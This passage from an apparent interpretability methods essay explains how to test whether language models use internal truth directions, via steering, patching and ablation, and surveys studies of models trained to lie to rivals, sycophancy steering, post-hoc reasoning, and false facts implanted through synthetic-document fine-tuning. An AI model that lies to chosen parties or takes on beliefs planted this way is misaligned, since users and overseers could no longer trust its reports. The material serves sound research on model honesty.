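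To reverse a claim's truth value along the candidate direction, the experimenter must push true claims down and false claims up. If she pushes every item the same way, she can't distinguish a truth feature from a tendency to give one particular answer. Swapping in the value the model produced when it read the opposite fact sets the sign automatically. But the two prompts must match token by token, so if "running" and "cancelled" take up different numbers of tokens, she must align the prompts by hand.

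The model may also spread truth over more than one direction. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, learned which subspace of the activations to swap between correct and incorrect answers to flip the model's prediction. They tried subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions in five models, and the best size was between one and five dimensions in each. Flipping a single direction could therefore miss part of the feature, in which case the experimenter can swap several directions at once.

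### Layer, token position and dose

The intervention has to come after the model has formed its estimate and before later computations use it. The layer where a probe works best may be too late. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both high-stakes situations and sycophancy, while detection worked best at layer 20 for high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy.

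Steering at a middle layer, the usual choice, can also fail. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to make two small models answer "Paris" where the right answer was "London". Steering had no effect at the middle layer but worked at a later one. Billa found this later layer by converting the activations at each layer directly into next-token probabilities and checking where the right answer ranked first. This method suits a consumer that produces a single word, but a fact used in a chain of reasoning may have to be changed much earlier, before the model has turned it into a word.

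Marks and Tegmark use a more general method to locate the information. They replace *all* the activations at one layer and token with those from the run with the edited prompt. If the consumer doesn't change, the information isn't passing through that layer and token, and there is little point in testing a direction there. If the consumer does change, the experimenter can test how much of the effect the candidate accounts for. She should choose the layer on one set of items and report results on another, because the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck.

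The natural positions to steer are the end of the claim and any later place where the text repeats it. Steering at every token, as Cho and colleagues did, also changes how the model represents the question, the instructions and its own answer, so it can show that a direction matters but not that the model got this particular claim wrong.

The dose needs a unit that makes directions of different lengths comparable. Bajwa and Poesio use the same one as Marks and Tegmark, the gap between the averages of the two classes. Larger doses can degrade the output while still scoring as a success. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, an automatic checker counted 27.6% of outputs as following the system prompt, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. They therefore scored only genuine text. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy experiment, a dose of 1 along the difference of means raised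 the sycophancy grade on arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, while the coherence grade fell to 4.2. An experimenter who looked only at the sycophancy grade would mistake this for control of the behaviour.

### Candidates that overlap

Two candidates fitted on similar data usually point partly the same way, so moving one also moves the other. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ both have length 1 and that their cosine, $a \cdot b$, is 0.6, as with $a = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = (1, 0)$ in two dimensions. Adding $a$ to the activations raises the reading of $a$ by 1 and the reading of $b$ by 0.6. If a consumer then fails, the change in either reading could be the cause.

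The remedy is to move the activations only along the part of $a$ that is orthogonal to $b$:

$$a_\perp = \frac{a - (a \cdot b)\,b}{\lVert a - (a \cdot b)\,b \rVert} = \frac{(0.6, 0.8) - 0.6\,(1, 0)}{0.8} = (0, 1)$$

A unit shift along $a_\perp$ raises the reading of $a$ by 0.8 and leaves the reading of $b$ unchanged, so raising the reading of $a$ by a full unit takes a dose of 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the cosine between $a$ and $b$ were 0.95, the dose would be about 3.2, which may well push the activations out of their normal range. Fitting the probes on disagreement items helps here too, since it tends to make the candidate directions less similar. In Jayabahu's reward-trained models, the direction fitted on ally trials and the direction fitted on both kinds of trial were nearly identical in the early layers, but their cosine at the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59.

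She should also move the part of $b$ that is orthogonal to $a$ and repeat the calculation. Suppose the consumer reads a third direction halfway between $a$ and $b$, $c = (0.89, 0.45)$. A unit shift along either orthogonal part then changes the reading of $c$ by 0.45. Two moderate effects of similar size may therefore mean that neither candidate is quite the feature the model uses.

The same problem arises with features that nobody has looked for. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) treats activations as sums of a few features from a large set, and compares the effect changing one feature should have with the actual effect. In its numerical example, the gap shrank when the features overlapped less.

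Even if two directions are orthogonal at one layer, ablating one can still change the other at later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two refusal directions built to be exactly orthogonal, and ablating one in the earlier layers weakened the other in the later layers. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, which counts two directions as independent only if ablating one leaves the strength of the other unchanged throughout the model.

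If the model computes *H* from *W*, the two will not be independent in this sense, because flipping *W* at an early layer will also change *H*. To control for this, the experimenter can record the readings of *H* in an undisturbed run and restore them at each later layer while *W* stays flipped. Any damage that remains can't have come through the *H* direction.

### Directions that read well and directions that steer well

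So far, one direction has served both to read a candidate and to move it. But the best direction for reading is often not the best one for moving. Suppose that the first of two activation numbers reflects truth and also how formal the sentence is, while the second reflects only formality. True and false statements differ by 2 on the first number and by 0 on the second. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because formality moves both. The best linear probe is

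$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu \propto (1, -0.8)$$

where $\Delta\mu = (2, 0)$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together within a class. The probe subtracts most of the second number, which cancels much of the formality in the first. The gap between the classes rises from 2 standard deviations to 3.3, which takes the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99 if the numbers are normally distributed.

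Steering along $w$, however, lowers the second number by 0.8 for every unit it adds to the first. Changing whether a statement is true never has this effect, and lowering the second number doesn't help if the model's computation of truth uses only the first. Steering along the difference of means changes only the first number, so a push of the same length changes it more.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions ranging from one similar to $w$ to the difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, they chose each dose so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes were near the $w$ end, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means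 scored 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

The pattern has exceptions. Bajwa and Poesio found that, for deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was best for reading and the difference of means was best for steering. For sycophancy, they found that a difference of means was best for reading and a variant of logistic regression was best for steering. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment, the direction that best separated the two outcomes across four kinds of conflict raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to only 15.6%. The average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

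Jayabahu's steering experiments show a clear difference between two candidate directions, the first fitted on ally trials and the second on both ally and rival trials. In a Gemma-2-9B instructed to lie to rivals, steering along the first direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers, on rival trials with bit 1, between 16% and 93%. Steering along the second, which decoded the bit perfectly, moved it only between 37% and 52%, from a baseline of 42%. In the model trained to lie to every rival, the second direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the push was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation vector.

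The models may still use that direction, since much larger pushes did have an effect. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, pushing by 2.18 times the typical length made 57% of answers truthful on rival trials with bit 1. At layer 24 of the instructed Gemma model, both directions controlled the answer completely at 0.92 times the typical length and above. Most of the experiments pushed every trial the same way. On inferred bits, pushing along the ally direction made truthful answers more common when the bit was 1 and less common when it was 0, or the reverse. The model may be using a truth feature, or the push may just favour one answer. When a model never tells rivals the truth, the experiment can't detect a push that would make it lie more.

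If a model in the game computes its lie from its estimate of the bit, then flipping the estimate should make it accidentally tell rivals the truth. In the model that always lied, pushes in either direction almost never had this effect. The model may have already worked out its answer by layer 32, so that the estimate no longer mattered there. This fits the finding that the ally probe starts to rank rival trials backwards only in the later layers. However, replacing all the activations at the same place flipped every answer, so the model was still using some of the information there.

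A direction can also steer the model's output even if the model doesn't use it for that purpose. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes features that arise when one direction discriminates between inputs, a separate one steers the output, and the two are causally independent. Suppose the activation's value along direction $d$ is −1 for false claims and +1 for true ones, but no later layer reads it. Changing the value along another direction $s$ changes the answer, but that value is the same for all claims. The value along the blend $v = (d + s)/\sqrt{2}$ then differs between true and false claims because of $d$. Swapping that value from a true claim into a false one adds $d + s$ to the activations, and the $s$ part changes the answer. The experimenter would conclude that the model uses $v$ as a truth feature, although the truth information in $d$ never affects the answer. The difference of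 means avoids this problem because the value along $s$ has the same average in both classes and cancels out.

It is therefore reasonable to read each candidate with an accurate probe and move it with a difference of means. Before testing any consumers, the experimenter should check that the push shifts the reading of the candidate's own probe by the normal gap between true and false claims and barely changes the reading of the other candidate's probe. If the other reading does change, she can subtract just enough of the other candidate's difference of means to cancel the change.

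### Control directions and the changed fact

Experimenters usually steer along random directions and directions orthogonal to the candidate as controls, to measure how much an irrelevant change disrupts the model. Cho and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 617 questions that invite common misconceptions. Going from the most negative to the most positive steering strength cut the error rate by 9.1 percentage points along their correctness direction, and changed it by 0.8 points along random directions and 0.3 points along orthogonal ones.

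In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, a random direction is already almost orthogonal to any candidate, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so random and orthogonal directions are nearly the same control. Pushing the model along either may disturb it much less than an equally long push along the candidate. Sadeghi and Becker instead match directions by their side effect on unrelated text. Steering three models towards "unknown" raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 points on questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Random directions with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so disturbance alone accounted for nearly a third of the apparent effect in the second model.

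A stricter control applies the same direction at the same strength to a different claim. The prompt could also mention that the station café is open, which has no bearing on the booking. If flipping the café claim disrupts the booking as much as flipping the claim about the train, the intervention is disrupting how the model represents truth in general, or its ability to plan.

The experimenter also needs to know how much a fully successful flip would lower the model's score. She can measure this by editing the prompt to say that the train runs, while still marking the answers against the original key. A model that responds properly to the new fact will book the 9:15 and be marked wrong. Some answers will still be marked correct, because the model guesses or the same booking suits both cases.

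### The consumer effect

Let $S$ be the share of items on which a consumer, such as the booking, succeeds by the original answer key. The *consumer effect* is

$$\text{CE} = \frac{S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{flip}}}{S_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{fact changed}}}$$

Suppose the four measurements come out as follows.

| Condition | What the experimenter does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 0.90 |
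| Control | Moves the activations along an unrelated direction with the same side effect | 0.87 |
| Flip | Gives the candidate the opposite reading | 0.55 |
| Fact changed | Edits the prompt so that the train runs | 0.20 |

The effect is (0.87 − 0.55) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.32 / 0.70, or about 0.46. After correction for the disturbance, flipping the candidate does about 46% as much harm as changing the fact. If she had measured the flip against the base instead of the control, she would have got 0.50. The normalised indirect effect is a similar ratio, but it uses the probability of the word "TRUE" and does not correct for disturbance.

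Dividing the fall in success by the effect of changing the fact makes consumers comparable. A prediction of the departure board may depend entirely on whether the train is running, while a booking depends on it only for passengers who have no alternative. The same fall in success would therefore mean different things for each. If changing the fact barely affects success, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless, so the experimenter should set a minimum effect in advance and drop consumers that fall below it.

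The ratio is also less precise than two decimal places suggest. With 200 independent items in each condition, the 95% interval around 0.46 runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.58. Using the same items in all four conditions will usually narrow this interval. Comparing two candidates requires even more items, because both effects are uncertain.

An effect of 0.46 could mean that the consumer relies on the candidate entirely for about half the items and not at all for the rest, that it combines the candidate with other information on every item, or that the intervention flipped only part of the feature. Results for individual items can help distinguish these cases. The experimenter should also check how the model failed. If it booked the 9:15 in 40 of the 45 failures per hundred items, it usually acted as though the train were running. If it did so in only 10, most of the failures had some other cause,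 and the consumer effect overstates the evidence that the candidate represents this fact.

A consumer may copy "cancelled" straight from the prompt, so a consumer effect below 1 does not prove that the model has a second estimate of the truth. Conversely, a flip can do harm only through a verdict the model has written, which is another reason not to ask for one before the task.

### Flips that have no effect

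A consumer effect near zero could mean that the consumer doesn't use the candidate or that the flip failed. The most common reason to suspect failure is redundancy. Suppose a model stores two copies of its estimate, each with a reading of +1 for "true", and a consumer adds them and acts on the sign of the total. Ablating one copy reduces the total from 2 to 1, so the consumer behaves as before. Flipping that copy to −1 makes the total 0, which favors neither answer. Steering it to −3 makes the total −2, so the consumer behaves as if the claim were false. Someone who only ablated the copy might conclude that it doesn't matter, and someone who only steered it strongly might conclude that it determines everything, although the consumer gives both copies equal weight in each case.

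Something like this may have happened in *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models. Steering along its two directions changed the models' judgements, but ablating them had almost no selective effect. The paper attributes this to redundant encoding and claims only that the directions are sufficient to change the judgements, not that they are necessary for them.

Jayabahu checked whether ablation had removed the information. After ablating one direction at layer 32, a newly fitted probe could still read the secret bit perfectly. Removing up to eight directions lowered the new probe's score to about 0.6, compared with 0.58 for shuffled labels, so a trace probably remained. The model kept answering allies correctly throughout. Because the bit had survived, Jayabahu drew no conclusion about whether the model used it.

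Cho and colleagues report that after they erased their direction, a detector could tell correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance in all five models they tested. They call the direction necessary. Their result shows that the detector needs the direction, but it doesn't show that the models' own answers depend on it.

Copies of the estimate may also sit at different tokens. The word "cancelled", the full stop after the claim and a later mention of the train can all carry it, and a consumer can read any of them. The experimenter can find these copies by replacing all the activations at each token in turn with those from the edited prompt. She can then flip the candidate at the tokens where this changes the consumer, first one at a time and then all together. If the joint flip disrupts the consumer much more than any single flip, the model has been relying on several copies.

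Later layers can also undo a flip. They read from other tokens besides the one the experimenter changed, so they may restore the original estimate. She can detect this by reading the candidate again in the later layers, with a probe fitted for each layer and then frozen. If the reading has returned to its original value, she can set it to the flipped value at every layer from that point on. This maintains the flip but disturbs the model more, so the control directions need the same treatment.

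Finally, a flip may push the activations to values that never occur in normal use. Cho and colleagues estimate that, at the layer where detection works best, activations vary in only about 8 to 12 of the hundreds or thousands of available dimensions. Most pushes will move the activations outside that region, and behavior outside it is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Swapping keeps the candidate's reading within its usual range, but it still creates an unusual combination, because the train is cancelled in the text and running according to the estimate.

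The relation between dose and effect helps identify this problem. If a consumer uses the candidate, the harm should begin within the normal range of readings and be nearly complete when the reading reaches the opposite class's average. If success stays level until the dose is several times that size and then collapses, the model is probably breaking down. Billa also suggests adding small random pushes at each layer and measuring how much the output changes. Where it changes a lot, the representation is unstable and steering will have unpredictable effects.

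## Testing dependence in multi-step reasoning

Stich thought that a belief should be able to combine with almost any other to produce new conclusions, so reasoning is a natural first place to test for dependence. The experimenter needs a claim that the model can correctly judge true or false, and a question about something else whose answer depends on that claim. She reverses the reading along the candidate direction at the claim and checks whether the model reaches the conclusion that would follow if the claim had the opposite truth value.

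### A two-step item

Suppose a prompt describes a crate of spiders that has arrived at a museum with a label saying "Spiders are insects." The museum keeps insects in the blue room, coins in the red room, paintings in the yellow room and everything else in the green room. To choose the right room for the crate, the model has to work out that spiders are not insects and then apply the museum's rule, which gives the green room. If the label were right, the answer would be the blue room. Because the experimenter made up the rule, the model can't have learned the answer in training.

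She can push the model's activations along the candidate direction at the full stop that ends the label. The label should also come before the rule, so that the model can't yet have worked out anything about rooms when it reaches that full stop. A push there then can't simply be a push towards the answer "blue".

Many people call spiders insects, so this is also a disagreement item. A model that reasoned from its estimate of human opinion would probably choose the blue room without any intervention.

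Suppose the model correctly answers "No" when asked whether spiders are insects, but this answer depends on a report-driving feature *R*, while its reasoning depends on a world-model feature *W*. Both are "false" at the label. The table shows the expected results of setting one of them to "true".

| Change at the label | Asked whether spiders are insects | Names a room straight away | Writes a verdict first, then names a room |
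|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Green | Green |
| *W* set to "true" | No | Blue | Green or blue |
| *R* set to "true" | Yes | Green | Blue |
| Very large push along an unrelated direction | Yes or no | Any room | Any room |

The two features have different effects when the model names a room straight away. If it writes a verdict first, *R* can also change which room it names.

The model might also go straight from "spiders" to "not insects" without using the label. Setting *W* to "true" at the label would then have no effect, even though the model represents spiders as non-insects. The experimenter can make the label matter by turning it into a quiz answer. For example, Rita wrote "Spiders are insects" in a quiz where people with a correct answer collect a prize at the blue desk and everyone else goes to the green desk. The model now has to evaluate the sentence to find Rita's desk. But this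 is close to asking for a verdict, so *R* might also affect the answer. It makes sense to use both kinds of item and give more weight to the crate when it shows an effect.

### Telling a directed change from damage

The museum has four rooms so that the experimenter can distinguish random errors from changes directed toward the room that the opposite truth value implies. Suppose she flips the candidate direction on 100 items that the model originally got right. The model still answers 25 correctly, names the room implied by the opposite truth value on 60, and names one of the other two rooms on 15. If the flip had only disrupted the model's reasoning, the model would choose each wrong room about equally often. The 15 answers suggest seven or eight random guesses per wrong room, so about 52 of the 60 are probably directed changes.

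This correction isn't possible with yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses will give the "flipped" answer half the time. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. Strong steering along random directions changed about half the answers.

The model might also disregard the claim rather than treat it as having the opposite truth value. This is a real possibility, because *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found a direction that controls whether a model uses a written reasoning step. When a step contained an inserted error, steering the model away from using that step could restore the right final answer. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter can delete the claim from the prompt, see what the model concludes, and keep only items where this answer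 differs from the one the flip should produce. For example, the spider crate still goes to the green room without its label, so an answer of "blue" can't come from ignoring the label.

She also needs questions whose answers the flip shouldn't change, such as where the museum keeps a Roman coin. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) includes such cases in its score. The experiment replaced a model's representation of a belief with the average representation from 500 examples in which that belief was strong, then checked the model's recommendation. The score averages accuracy on cases where the new belief should change the recommendation and accuracy on cases where it shouldn't. A model that always or never changes its recommendation scores at most 50%. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but replacing its representation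 no longer steered the recommendation.

Finally, she should check that the push has the intended effect in the actual prompt. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) steered along a direction that made a model more likely to answer "yes" in simple contexts. On one set of questions, about chakras, the same push had opposite effects in an empty prompt and in a full conversation. Written reasoning can also run to many paragraphs, so a direction calibrated on single sentences may work differently by the end.

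### The hidden route and the written route

A model can get from a premise to a conclusion in two ways. In the hidden route, it combines the premise with the rule in its activations and writes only "green". In the written route, it first writes a chain of thought, such as "Spiders are not insects, so the crate belongs with everything else", and then reads this text when it names the room.

To measure the two routes separately, the experimenter records the model's reasoning text twice, once normally and once with the candidate flipped. She then combines the activations from one condition with the text from the other. Let $C(p, t)$ be the share of items on which the model gives the flipped conclusion. Here $p$ is 1 if she flips the premise and 0 if not, and $t$ is 1 if the written steps come from the flipped run and 0 if they come from the normal one. Then

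$$\text{total} = C(1,1) - C(0,0)$$

$$\text{hidden} = C(1,0) - C(0,0)$$

$$\text{written} = C(0,1) - C(0,0)$$

Suppose $C(0,0)$ is 4%, $C(1,1)$ is 70%, $C(1,0)$ is 12% and $C(0,1)$ is 55%. The total effect is 66 points. The written route alone produces 51 of these and the hidden route alone produces 8. The remaining 7 appear only when both the premise and the text change. A test that let the model reason freely would measure the full 66 points, most of which could come from the model following a verdict it had just written.

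The cleanest way to stop the model from reasoning in text is to make it name the room in its first word, but many models can't solve harder problems this way. On a logical deduction task, Gemma 2 9B got 89.6% right with written reasoning and 65.4% without, according to Cox and colleagues. Forbidding written reasoning on such a task would therefore make the model get many problems wrong before the experimenter intervened. On questions about whether a social interaction is acceptable, written reasoning made almost no difference (88.6% against 89.8%).

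For harder problems she can keep the written steps fixed, as in $C(1,0)$. But if they contain "Spiders are not insects", the model can read the correct premise there and may ignore the flipped one, so a small hidden effect would be hard to interpret. She should instead fix a text that covers the other reasoning steps and leaves the premise out, for example "The museum sorts by type of object, so the next step is to find the right category." She should write or choose this text before seeing any results. If she instead discarded the runs in which a verdict appeared, she would be selecting items by something the flip may have caused.

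Even when the model writes no intermediate text, the flip may change its answer without going through the inference. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) faces a similar problem. Its experiments study a model that reads a sequence and represents a *belief state*, from which one can calculate the probabilities of the next token. Those probabilities are part of the belief state, so steering it could change the output without any inference. The paper therefore also steers along a direction that leaves the implied next-token probabilities unchanged, and reports a distinctive effect on the model's representations. It also reads the later layers to see whether they represent what the new belief implies. In the museum example, the experimenter could fit a probe for "this crate belongs in the blue room" and check whether its output rises in the layers after the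 flip, before the model names a room.

### What interventions on written reasoning have found

Cox and colleagues show why a false premise in a model's written reasoning need not cause its false conclusion: the model may have settled on its answer before it began to reason. They gave five models four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and fitted a difference-of-means direction to the models' final answers, using activations from just before the reasoning began. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this direction predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9. Prediction was weakest on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where the models probably worked out the answer as they wrote.

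Then they pushed along the direction at every token of the response. In every combination, this changed more answers than random pushes did. A GPT-5-mini judge checked whether the premises in the resulting texts were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. In some texts, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that they didn't support. In others, it invented a premise to fit the answer. In one example, a model judging a sentence about Lionel Messi wrote that he was a basketball player.

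Here the answer came before the premise. In the museum example, a model that writes "Spiders are insects, so the crate goes in the blue room" may also have settled on the blue room before the premise. Moving activations along the direction only at the label, before the rule appears, rules this out.

Cox and colleagues also edited the reasoning text without editing the activations. When they replaced the text with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. When they replaced it with reasoning that led to the wrong answer, more than half the answers changed on one task, spotting anachronisms, for all five models. The models didn't need the text on that task, but wrong reasoning could still change their answers. So a large effect from replacing the text doesn't show that the model would have depended on the original text.

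Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measured the written route by patching. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and recorded how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. They did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens. If the two falls are $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_c$, their index is

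$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_r - \Delta_c)}{\Delta_r + \Delta_c}$$

with a correction that sets the index to zero when both falls are tiny. A fall of 0.9 for the reasoning tokens and 0.3 for the others gives 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

On questions that need several facts, the index averaged over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and it was zero at every layer for Qwen3-4B. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it was close to zero for almost every item. If the written reasoning had no effect on these questions, it would be easier to use them to test truth directions, and they are useful for this because human opinion and the truth differ on them. But Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model may read its reasoning in an early layer and move the information to other tokens. Patching the reasoning tokens in later layers would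 then have no effect, even though the model had used the text. The index is therefore more useful for finding where the written reasoning affects the answer than for proving that it has no effect.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested dependence by editing the text of the reasoning. He reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of a system built on GPT-4o, let the system continue from there, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge whether the final answer had changed. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. He calls the first two results "reasoning theater". But the system often identified and corrected the contradiction in its next steps, as a reasoner with a firm view should when there is a false statement in its reasoning. The percentages should also be treated with caution, because the preprint announces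 500 questions but describes an audit of 30 reasoning traces, which are too few to produce these three figures.

People may not be able to tell by reading which written sentence a conclusion depends on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 simple maths problems. Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence out of four, and they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

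In one item, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gave this distance, but the later sentence depended instead on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model wrote that it should perhaps find something else first. The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but the final answer may not have depended on the deleted sentence. An experimenter who removes the sentences that carry a premise should therefore measure the effect on the conclusion as well as on the next sentence.

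Steering has been less successful at improving the quality of reasoning. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which the model can backtrack while it searches for a solution. A probe could detect whether the reasoning was correct, but steering along the directions brought no consistent improvement. This doesn't tell us much about truth directions, since whether reasoning is going well is a different property from whether a premise is true, but it is another case in which steering along a readable direction failed to help the model reason. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise found that editing the reasoning text redirected the model's preferences far more than editing a hidden representation did.

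### Moving a premise along a truth direction

The most direct existing test is by Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They used school science questions in which some premises support one answer and contradict another. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there support "December" as the month with the shortest days and contradict "June". In the prompt, "is correct" followed each premise and the proposed answer.

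One experiment shifted the activations of the premises in Llama2-13b towards "false" along several truth directions. Each shift was as long as the distance between the average activations of true and false statements, and was applied in layers 8 to 14 to the word "correct" and the full stop after it. The proposed answer was then read along the same direction. Answers the premises supported became less probable and answers they contradicted became more probable, which is what should happen if the model treats the premises as false.

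The opposite signs are the most convincing part of this result, because a push that simply leaked from the premises into the answer, or made everything look less true, would have lowered both kinds of answer. But the largest change was only about ten percentage points. For comparison, in the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, changing "correct" to "incorrect" after the premises lowered one probe's average reading of supported answers from 0.92 to 0.60. The models and probes may differ too much to give an exact ratio, but the push seems to have had a much smaller effect than changing the text.

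There are three further reasons for caution:

1. Schouten and colleagues read the result with a probe, so they showed that one reading along a direction affects another. They didn't show that the model's own answer would change.
2. The readings also respond to irrelevant text. Probes fitted on questions without premises often moved about as much for an unrelated or scrambled premise as for the real one. A control that pushes an unrelated premise would help.
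3. The premises are uncontroversial, so the direction could carry the model's estimate of what people believe. It could even carry something more superficial, such as whether the text has just called a statement correct.

Schouten and colleagues examined this last possibility by comparing two ways a model could treat a premise labelled "incorrect". It could accept the label, or it could ignore it and rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B accepted the label more than the untuned version did. A direction from such a model may therefore track what the prompt asserts. Flipping it could change a conclusion as a new supposition would, without changing the model's own estimate.

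### Facts implanted by training

There is more evidence on how reasoning changes when a model's beliefs are changed by other means. The earliest comes from attempts to edit single facts. Two benchmarks from 2023, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, test edited models with questions that combine the new fact with another one. For example, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome should also say that the Louvre is in Italy. Editing methods that made a model repeat the new fact often failed to change such answers. These benchmarks now matter mainly as early evidence that a model's report can change while its inferences stay the same.

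In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. These were events set after the model's training data ended, false versions of known events, subtle technical errors, and absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, an edit to the model's weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

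The reasoning tests gave the model tasks that involved the fact without asking about it directly. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules of a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and ambiguous answers didn't count. Editing the weights mostly failed to make the model reason from the false fact, whereas the prompt and the synthetic documents usually succeeded, though less often for absurd facts in the practical tasks.

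Slocum and colleagues then told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to criticise a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue with it over four turns. The prompted and edited models often stopped asserting the false fact, while those trained on documents mostly kept asserting it unless it was absurd. Making a trained Qwen3-32B model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. If the model settled on one version early in its reasoning, it rarely switched later, which is another reason to prevent early verdicts.

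After training on many paraphrases of the same text, the model answered direct questions about the false fact roughly as well as it did after training on varied documents. But training on varied documents made it much better at applying the fact in tasks, implications and estimates. Training can therefore lead models to report a fact similarly but reason with it very differently.

They also fitted truth probes on general-knowledge statements and applied them to the implanted facts. For both the prompted models and those trained on documents, the probes usually classified the false version as true and the original as false, except for the absurd facts. Probe and behaviour parted in two places:

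- *Prompted facts.* The probe read the false fact as true, and the model used it in its reasoning, but then often gave it up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't really believed it. One could also say that the model believed it until it got a reason to doubt it. In either case, the probe's reading didn't predict how firmly the model would hold on to the fact.
- *Absurd facts.* The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A single reading can't match both behaviours.

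A second kind of probe gave different results for many facts of the same sort. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter model and also used 20 ordinary true facts. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were all the false facts dated after the training data and three of the five false versions of earlier events. This could mean that the model keeps a trace of the truth, but the probes may also respond to the style of the synthetic documents, which use more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. Slocum and colleagues warn that a difference in representation needn't mean that the model disbelieves a fact.

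Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and tested it on facts it hadn't seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% for the original model to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000.

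They tested indirect reasoning in the same ways as Slocum and colleagues. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A question about causal implications asked for the highest national capital in North America, and a *Fermi estimate*, a rough calculation of an unknown quantity, asked for the elevation of Canada's capital. On both kinds of question, the model reasoned from the fact nearly as often as one trained on documents about that fact alone. It did less well on practical tasks, when users pushed back, and on facts dated after its training data.

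People and models can both reason from a supposition without believing it, so Sutradhar and Roger didn't count answers that cited the tag. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the tag. Further training that rewarded the smaller model for not mentioning the tag raised its score, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it may only have taught the model to rely on the tag without mentioning it.

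They therefore also converted the activations of the model's middle layers into words and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" came up. In the original model, these words came up much more strongly when the tag contained false facts than when it didn't. In the fine-tuned model, they came up about as weakly for false facts as for true ones. This suggests that the model no longer marks the facts as false, though a missing signal can't establish what it treats as true.

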